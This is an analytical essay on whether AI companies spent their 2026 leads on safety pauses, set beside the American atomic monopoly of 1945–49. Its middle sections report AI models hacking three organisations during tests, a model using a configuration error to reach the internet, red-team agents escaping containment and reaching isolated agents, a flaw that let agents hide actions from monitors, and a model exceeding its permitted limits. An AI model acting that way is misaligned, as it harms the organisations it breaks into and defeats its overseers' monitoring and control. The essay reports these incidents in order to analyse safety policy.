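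He also thought that developers could gain this time without giving up the American lead, which is harder to believe. In November he wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese companies slowed half as much as American ones, a lead of that size would allow a delay of one to two years under the earlier formula, but the delay would use up the whole lead. To gain the time and keep the lead, American companies would need a Chinese slowdown as well, or more effective chip controls.

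Anthropic calls its general strategy a "race to the top". Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this means trying to show that careful practices are possible and to make competitors want to copy them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in those practices. He thinks this works best for a company in the lead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. On this account, a lead is mostly useful for influencing rivals, and a company that spent its lead on safety work would lose some of that influence.

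thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that if the method also works from second place, as Amodei concedes, Anthropic has less reason to be first. He considers the standards Anthropic is setting "woefully inadequate" in any case. Amodei still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi could find no explanation of how Anthropic would discover this.

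### Holding back Mythos

The longest delay of 2026 was to a finished model, Anthropic's Mythos. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held it back for four months for safety reasons and had turned away customers controlled by the Chinese state (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). According to *Same Song, New Ticker* on Tech Trenches, a sceptical programmer's blog, the delay lasted from February to June, and Amodei thought it had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

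Anthropic's chief executive was saying here that the company had used up part of its lead for the sake of safety, though the lead he described was mainly commercial, the period in which Anthropic sold something no rival offered. Delaying the release may even have protected Anthropic's research lead, since rivals had less time to copy Mythos. The delay will also have cost Anthropic some revenue that it could have spent on chips, so its research may have suffered a smaller, indirect setback.

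### The summer's security failures

In July and August, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work because their models had attacked real organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. Hugging Face detected an intrusion in mid-July, and about a week later OpenAI acknowledged that its AI was responsible. OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations.

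OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning training it was doing to prepare its latest models for release. It announced the pause, which lasted two weeks, on 18 August. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside firms and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

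Both companies paused to repair something. A company whose tests leak onto the internet has to fix them just as urgently wherever it stands in the race. The pauses were also narrow. OpenAI stopped one kind of training, and Anthropic stopped outside tests and some training environments. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down.

Such repairs are a kind of safety work, and they still use time in which rivals can catch up. They show that a company will stop when its own model has just broken into someone else's computers. The strategy requires a company to stop before it has that kind of proof, which is much harder, as the managers in the *AI 2027* scenario found.

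### OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. In this broader pause, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for its most advanced models and also stopped using them internally, which slowed research that depended on them.

OpenAI used the pause to test its defences by setting teams of AI agents to break out of restricted research environments. According to a company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated from them. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. It fixed the faults, tightened its network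 restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, after eleven days.

Outsiders can't confirm how well the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had separately found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told both groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

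Like the August pause, this one was used to fix problems after an incident. Better containment makes it harder for a model to escape but does not change whether it would try. Eleven days was probably enough to find software faults, but it would not have been enough to learn much about why a model sought internet access, and there is no sign that OpenAI meant it to be.

Even so, the pause slowed research at a company that then held a narrow lead on Epoch AI's index of released models. In a 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI said the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. OpenAI did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, more than three weeks after the restart. Until then, a rival that had chosen to slow down at the same time would not have known that the pause was over.

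### GPT-6.1 Astra

While that pause was still in force, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU, the company's researchers had raised safety concerns, and OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do.

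OpenAI had released its GPT-6.2 models by 20 November, at most about seven weeks after it would have released GPT-6.1, so the decision amounted to a short release delay. It was probably also good for business, since few companies want to give an agent access to their systems if it may exceed its instructions. If so, the decision is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety and sales conflicted.

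### Anthropic's six-week delay

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November fits the strategy better. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and often the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, which would last at least six weeks. Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

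The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the company would continue smaller-scale research and development. Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

Anthropic described how it was using the time. It said it had already moved dozens of people from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) teams to security, alignment and monitoring, and was now moving well over 100. It also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, set up restricted computing environments to protect its most sensitive weights, and begun to review its training data to improve alignment. Moving staff is one of the ways of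 slowing down proposed in the strategy, and it may matter more than the change of date because the field has so few experienced safety researchers.

Unlike the other pauses, this one was not forced. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis rankings in November, with Google and OpenAI close behind, so it risked losing its lead. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The public scores support him, since only about seven weeks separated the top two American companies in September.

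The delay probably set Anthropic back less than six weeks. Its researchers could keep improving their methods on small models while they waited, so the large run may start from a better design. The company could also use the idle chips for customers or other experiments. Some of the work also protects the lead by making the company's weights harder to steal.

The delay came earlier than Greenblatt and Larsen would advise. Amodei doesn't think today's systems can build their successors without human help, so Anthropic is still some distance from the handoff. If AI research is going about twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, the roadmap's rough conversion makes safety research about 1.5 times faster, and six weeks would yield nine weeks of work. The same six weeks taken when AI research was going fifteen times faster would yield about thirty-one weeks of work. But Anthropic would still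 need six weeks to spare then, and better security now would help it keep them.

The following table shows how much of a seven-week lead each measure could have used up. The seven weeks is based on the September scores. Release delays count as zero because they don't slow research. The other figures are upper limits for a measure of the stated length, because no company stopped all its research.

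| Measure | What it delayed | Length | Largest share of a seven-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, from February | Release | 4 months | None |
| Anthropic halts outside tests and pauses riskier training environments, July and August | Research | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning, August | Research | 2 weeks | 29% |
| OpenAI pauses training and internal use of its best models, September | Research | 11 days | 22% |
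| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Up to 7 weeks, until a newer model | None |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, from November | Research | At least 6 weeks | 86% |

Tech Trenches makes a more basic objection, that nobody outside Anthropic can check the last row. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day the run begins. The best evidence that Anthropic did move the date is its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares. In the prospectus, which it filed on 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

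The prospectus also shows that the delay had been public for five weeks when the headlines appeared. Anthropic had listed it among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. The blogger complains that the company presented the delay as a danger to one audience and as leadership to another. Both descriptions can be accurate, though, and a company that spends its lead on safety should tell its investors about the downside.

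### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable models. It can use the model for safety and security work as soon as it approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait. He compares the requirement to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would keep automated research from accelerating out of control.

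A simplified calculation, not Amodei's own, shows why he wants a law for the longer wait. Suppose a company finishes a new model every six weeks, roughly Anthropic's pace over the summer, and each model makes research 20% faster than the one before. With a 14-day wait, the company works with the previous model a third of the time, and its research runs at about 94% of full speed. That falls to 77% with a 60-day wait and 68% with a 90-day wait.

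If a company waited 14 days and its rival had no such rule, a seven-week lead would last more than two years. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it would last five to seven months. If automated research became much more powerful and each new model doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would cut the pace to 83% of full speed and a 90-day wait to 23%. Like the AI Futures Project's nine-month version, the rule would therefore have most effect during a rapid burst of progress. The disadvantage to a company following it voluntarily would also be greatest then, as would the pressure to drop it.

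The exemption for safety work is another weakness. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. The two often overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better research assistant, and an agent that fixes security faults in the training system may also speed up training.

### What rewards and punishes a slowdown

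The most obvious pressure against slowing down is money. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" from launching models later. Customers may also worry that a supplier that promises to slow down will fall behind. Hornstein found in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges had already unsettled some of their startup customers.

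Rivals showed no sign of waiting, so customers who wanted the newest model could go elsewhere. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) noted that Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last one led a ranking of coding agents.

However, the cost may be smaller than it looks. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions of dollars on a race to build the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Training frontier models is expensive, and a company that trained fewer could use more of its chips to serve paying customers. If several companies agreed, they might slow down for commercial reasons and describe it as caution. Safety researchers would still gain time, but the slowdown would end as soon as racing became more profitable.

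Anthropic went public during its delay. It raised $81 billion in the largest initial share offering on record and began trading on 19 November. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then fell to around $1.3 trillion. On 30 November, when Amodei published his essay, its shares rose 15.9%, adding very roughly $200 billion to its market value.

The share price may have risen for reasons other than the pretraining delay, so the rise does not show that investors like slowdowns. Investors could have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier, and the price may already have reflected it. The index provider MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, as Tech Trenches notes, and funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares. The price may also have been recovering after a steep fall. The rise does suggest that a six-week delay did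 not frighten investors, but they might react very differently to a six-month delay, which would let several rivals pass.

A stock market listing helps the strategy in one way, because a company that must tell investors about serious risks can't easily hide a costly delay or invent one. But it also adds shareholders who can sell when growth slows. Employees who own shares can now see what caution costs them in the share price, and Anthropic relies on its employees to keep it cautious.

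Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have been pressing for more caution. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Parekh's (2026) summary of their account in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, many employees of both companies no longer believe that the companies' most capable internal models can be safely released. Some people in these debates would keep future models for internal use only, while others question whether to train them at all.

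Only the second of those positions would slow a company down in the race. Under the first, the company would withhold its best models from release, possibly for good, and the public would know less about the most powerful systems. Staff can influence such decisions, as the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests, but they may find it easier to stop a release than a training run, because a release has a date and a public audience.

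The American government mostly opposes slowing down. In September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. Later that month he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors that does not require anyone to slow down. Amodei welcomed it because it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. His plan needs much more from Washington, since he says some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's help. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Without government support, each company can slow down only as much as its own lead allows.

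OpenAI also asked for common rules on 30 November. It proposed a starting point for shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In the same statement, it gave reasons to keep racing. It said that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems.

### Whether slowdown talk protects incumbents

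Some critics think the companies' real aim is to keep others out. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video software company, argued that if rules apply to companies that can afford armies of lawyers, those companies will help write the rules and then shut others out. He also complained that Amodei had written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Commentators in Chinese state media similarly accuse some countries of trying to keep others out.

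Anthropic has an interest in such rules. A law that made every company wait 60 to 90 days would remove the main disadvantage of Anthropic's own restraint. Audits and embedded evaluators would be a small expense for a company worth more than a trillion dollars but a large one for a newcomer trying to reach the frontier. A company at the top of the rankings might also want them to stay as they are.

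But several of Amodei's positions would do little to protect an incumbent. thezvi quotes him as saying that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company trying to shield itself would ask for the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also be hardest on the company whose AI does the most research, because a follower with weaker systems loses less by not using its newest one. That would help rivals catch up with Anthropic, though the rule might still keep out companies that are not yet in the race.

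The charge is also weaker against the delay itself, because a company that wants to block competitors can lobby for rules without postponing its own next model, and Anthropic had decided on the delay before it published its proposals for legislation. Its motives could still be mixed, but the rules would have to be judged on their merits either way. If rapid self-improvement is as dangerous as Amodei thinks, a waiting period would be worthwhile even if it benefited Anthropic.

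Although thezvi wants much stricter rules, he shares Le Pogam's concern about who watches the regulators. He asks who would audit the companies' risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks a company acting in bad faith could easily produce a report that looked satisfactory. He also says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to comply with a California law while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as the one it actually follows.

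Embedded evaluators were supposed to help with this by seeing what a company did as well as what it wrote. thezvi reports that companies have let evaluators in but not given them an employee's full access, because the companies still have trade secrets to protect. An evaluator with full access could confirm when Anthropic planned to start pretraining, when it did, and how many of the reassigned staff were still doing safety work afterwards. In January, Anthropic will decide whether its safety work is good enough to begin pretraining, and without such an evaluator, outsiders will have only the company's account of its reasons.

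## The American atomic monopoly as a historical case

No AI company has had a lead of several years, so the companies' conduct can't show what a leader would do with one. The United States had such a lead in atomic weapons. It tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union didn't test one until August 1949. The government has since released many of the records, so historians can compare what American officials believed with what was true.

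### A race with a rival that had stopped

The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German scientists knew what he knew. At about the same time, as the Americans sped up, the Germans were giving up on a bomb because they had decided that it would take more effort than they could spare and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

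The Allies took more than two years to be sure that Germany was not close to a bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he couldn't accept this while any real possibility of a German bomb remained. By June, Secretary of War Henry Stimson was using the past tense when he described the race to members of Congress. In November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of an Allied mission that searched captured laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

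The work continued, though the first test was still eight months away. In April 1945 Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, argued that the bomb would help end the war sooner and save American lives, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. The war with Japan was a real reason to finish the bomb, so momentum doesn't fully explain why the work continued. But the project had started to avoid falling behind Germany, and staying ahead had since become a goal in itself.

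### The scientists who objected

On Christmas Eve 1944, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, where he had worked on the bomb as part of the British team. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that once he learned the Germans had given up on building a bomb, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". Security officials told him not to discuss his reasons, so his departure could hardly influence anyone else. His colleagues later told him why they had stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, but some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

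Rotblat's account may be too simple. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that the biographer Andrew Brown thinks the British also pushed Rotblat out. They were quarrelling with Groves over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and removing everyone who wasn't British from their team made the quarrel easier to settle.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory opposed a surprise atomic attack on Japan in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb first on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of many countries. They also argued that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay its start for the five or six years it needed to build a large stockpile. In effect they were recommending a release delay to protect the lead, on the reasoning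 that other countries would join the race reluctantly and on guesswork until someone showed that a bomb worked.

James Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. It is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Four senior physicists who advised the government, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

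Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the project, tried again on 17 July with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which 69 others at the laboratory signed. He argued that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on America, so the President should not use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. He added that the American lead "brings with it the obligation of restraint".

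Groves didn't pass the petition to Stimson's office until August, and an assistant there filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor President Truman read it before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that few of the signers could continue in weapons work after the war, often because they couldn't get security clearance.

Both documents dealt with how and when to use the bomb, and neither proposed slowing the project down. Both also had to pass through officials who had already decided. Employees of AI companies today are in a stronger position because they can publish open letters and talk to reporters, and evidence from 2026 suggests that they can sometimes stop a release.

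### How long the monopoly would last

Stimson told Truman in April 1945 that no other country could build a bomb for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly eventually (Stimson 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*). Estimates of how soon this would happen varied widely.

Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research, and his colleague James Conant gave the Soviet Union three or four years, according to OSTI, the technical information office of the US Energy Department. Franck and his colleagues thought other countries might need the same time to overcome the head start. The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on atomic policy, believed that the United States had a lead of three to ten years in production plants, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves said twenty years, and Truman thought the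 Soviets would never do it, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. The estimates imply these dates:

| Who made the estimate | When | Date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | Autumn 1944 | 1947 or 1948 |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 |
| Interim Committee | June 1945 | 1948 to 1955 |
| Groves | 1945 | About 1965 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
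| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| Actual test | | 29 August 1949 |

The Chicago scientists came closest to predicting when the Soviets would have a bomb. They reasoned that the basic physics was common knowledge and that Russian physicists were good enough to retrace the American steps. Groves relied on American industrialists, who assumed that Soviet industry would do things the way theirs did. Houghton calls this mirror-imaging. DuPont's president thought a plutonium plant would take the Soviets at least four or five years even with the basic plans. A Union Carbide executive estimated ten years for a different kind of plant. Groves told the public in 1948 that the Soviets couldn't have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them every blueprint.

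The CIA's estimates of the Soviet atomic bomb program got worse as analysts did more work on them. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces this mainly to beliefs about the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up rich ore around the world, and Western countries restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Analysts also trusted prewar geological surveys suggesting that the Soviets had little ore of their own.

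In early 1947 an informant at a chemical works in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, roughly 70 to 120 times the American rate. Calcium that pure is useful for extracting uranium metal from ore, and the works was making enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Aerial photographs supported the report. The analysts decided that the Soviets couldn't have that much ore and kept their old estimate. In fact the Soviet Union was mining poorer but usable ore in the Ural Mountains.

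A leader that had planned around these estimates would have run out of time. In July 1948 the CIA's most probable date for a Soviet bomb was five years away, but the monopoly lasted only fourteen more months. Even the CIA's earliest date was about ten months too late.

The American advantage in AI also depends partly on controlling a scarce input, computer chips. Chips are much harder to make than ore is to mine, so chip controls may last longer. But the CIA's mistake is a warning against assuming that a control is working and dismissing contrary evidence on that basis.

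### Spies and proof that it could be done

The analysts based their timetable on how long the same steps had taken the Americans, but a follower can skip some of those steps. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. When the Soviets tested their bomb in 1949, American analysts still didn't know how thoroughly the Soviets had penetrated the project, according to the National Security Archive.

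Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without it, the first Soviet test would have come in about 1950 or 1951, still well before the CIA's most probable date. The Soviets had to mine the uranium and build the reactors themselves, and stolen drawings were only partly useful for that work. Stealing an AI model's weights would save a follower much more time.

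Steury also mentions the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work. The Germans had given up partly because they doubted they could build one in time. After Hiroshima nobody could doubt that a bomb was possible, and Stalin made building one an urgent national project. At the pace of Soviet work before Hiroshima, the American lead would have looked much longer than four years. By using the bomb, the United States gave the Soviet Union a reason to speed up, as Franck and his colleagues had predicted.

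### Trying to trade the monopoly for an agreement

During the war, the physicist Niels Bohr argued for openness and international cooperation, since the Russians already knew about the project and would do everything they could to catch up. President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill rejected the idea in September 1944, according to Atomic Archive.

A year later Stimson proposed approaching the Soviet Union directly about controlling the bomb. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, he argued that whether the Soviets would be cooperative by the time they had the bomb mattered more than whether they needed four years or twenty to get it. He admitted that his proposal meant gambling on Soviet good faith, and that talks might give them the bomb a little sooner. He was proposing to give up some of the lead for a better chance of a safe outcome.

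The Cabinet was unenthusiastic. According to OSTI, polls that month found that about 70% of the public and over 90% of surveyed members of Congress opposed sharing atomic secrets. In the November *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves considered what to do with American bombs during negotiations. They assumed the country would keep making at least the explosive material.

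The government eventually offered a plan for international control, published in March 1946 by a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. The group thought inspectors alone couldn't prevent cheating if each country ran its own uranium mines and plants. They proposed that an international agency own the dangerous facilities and that countries do the harmless work themselves. If a country seized a plant, the others would be warned long before it could build a bomb.

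Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate, presented a tougher version at the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no country could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stockpile only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and it refused to give up its veto.

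Under the American plan, the Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors and abandon their own project while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have known how to make more even after it disposed of them. About two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States tested a bomb in the Pacific. A UN commission approved the plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further without Soviet agreement.

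Bostrom's suggestion that a frontrunner might use its lead to bring about global coordination has the same difficulty. Rivals would have to accept limits now in return for the leader's promise to give up its advantage later, and they would have to believe that promise. A more generous offer than the Baruch Plan might have done better, but Stalin's atomic bomb project was already under way, and he may have been unwilling to accept inspectors on any terms. The plan's failure is therefore weak evidence about how a different rival would respond.

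The United States did not deliberately use its lead to slow down between 1945 and 1949. Bomb production did slow after the war, but mainly because scientists went back to their universities and the reactors developed faults. The stockpile still grew from about two bombs at the end of 1945 to 13 in 1947 and about 170 in 1949. Truman responded to the end of the monopoly by ordering work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb.

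### How far the comparison with AI goes

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, uses the Manhattan Project as a guide for people in AI companies. He says that if he had joined the project to stop Hitler, he would have wanted to stop once Hitler was no longer likely to get the bomb. He advises anyone in a race to write down beforehand what would make them stop, including a lead so large that going faster is unnecessary. An AI company that reached that point could stay open, stop making its models more intelligent, and work on making them reliable.

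Saunders also wants racers to keep checking how close their rivals are, so that they don't rush to beat rivals who are far behind. American officials overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb and then underestimated the Soviet Union's. The first mistake gave them a reason to hurry and the second made an agreement seem less urgent, so both favoured continuing work on the bomb. AI companies could make either mistake, because they can't test their rivals' unreleased models.

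The comparison is weaker on safety. The Manhattan Project's scientists understood the physics well enough to calculate, before the first test, that the explosion would not set fire to the atmosphere. Saunders accepts the decision to run the test because the evidence was overwhelming, but doubts that AI developers will have a theory that allows such precise estimates of risk. A bomb also has no goals, so the danger came from the people who might use it, and more laboratory time would not have removed it. American leaders therefore had much less reason to slow down than the developer of an AI system that might be scheming, and their refusal to do so is only limited evidence of what such a developer would choose.

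The Manhattan Project was also a secret government programme with one customer. Stopping it would not have lowered a share price or sent customers to a rival. The president could have ordered the whole project to stop, whereas an AI company can stop only its own work. But a stockpile of bombs didn't help to design the next bomb, so the atomic lead never grew by itself as a lead in AI might.

Jeffrey Ding argues that AI may affect national power as slowly as electricity did. If he is right, no single event will end an American monopoly as the Soviet atomic test did in 1949, and a lead of a few months or years will matter much less than either side in the race believes.
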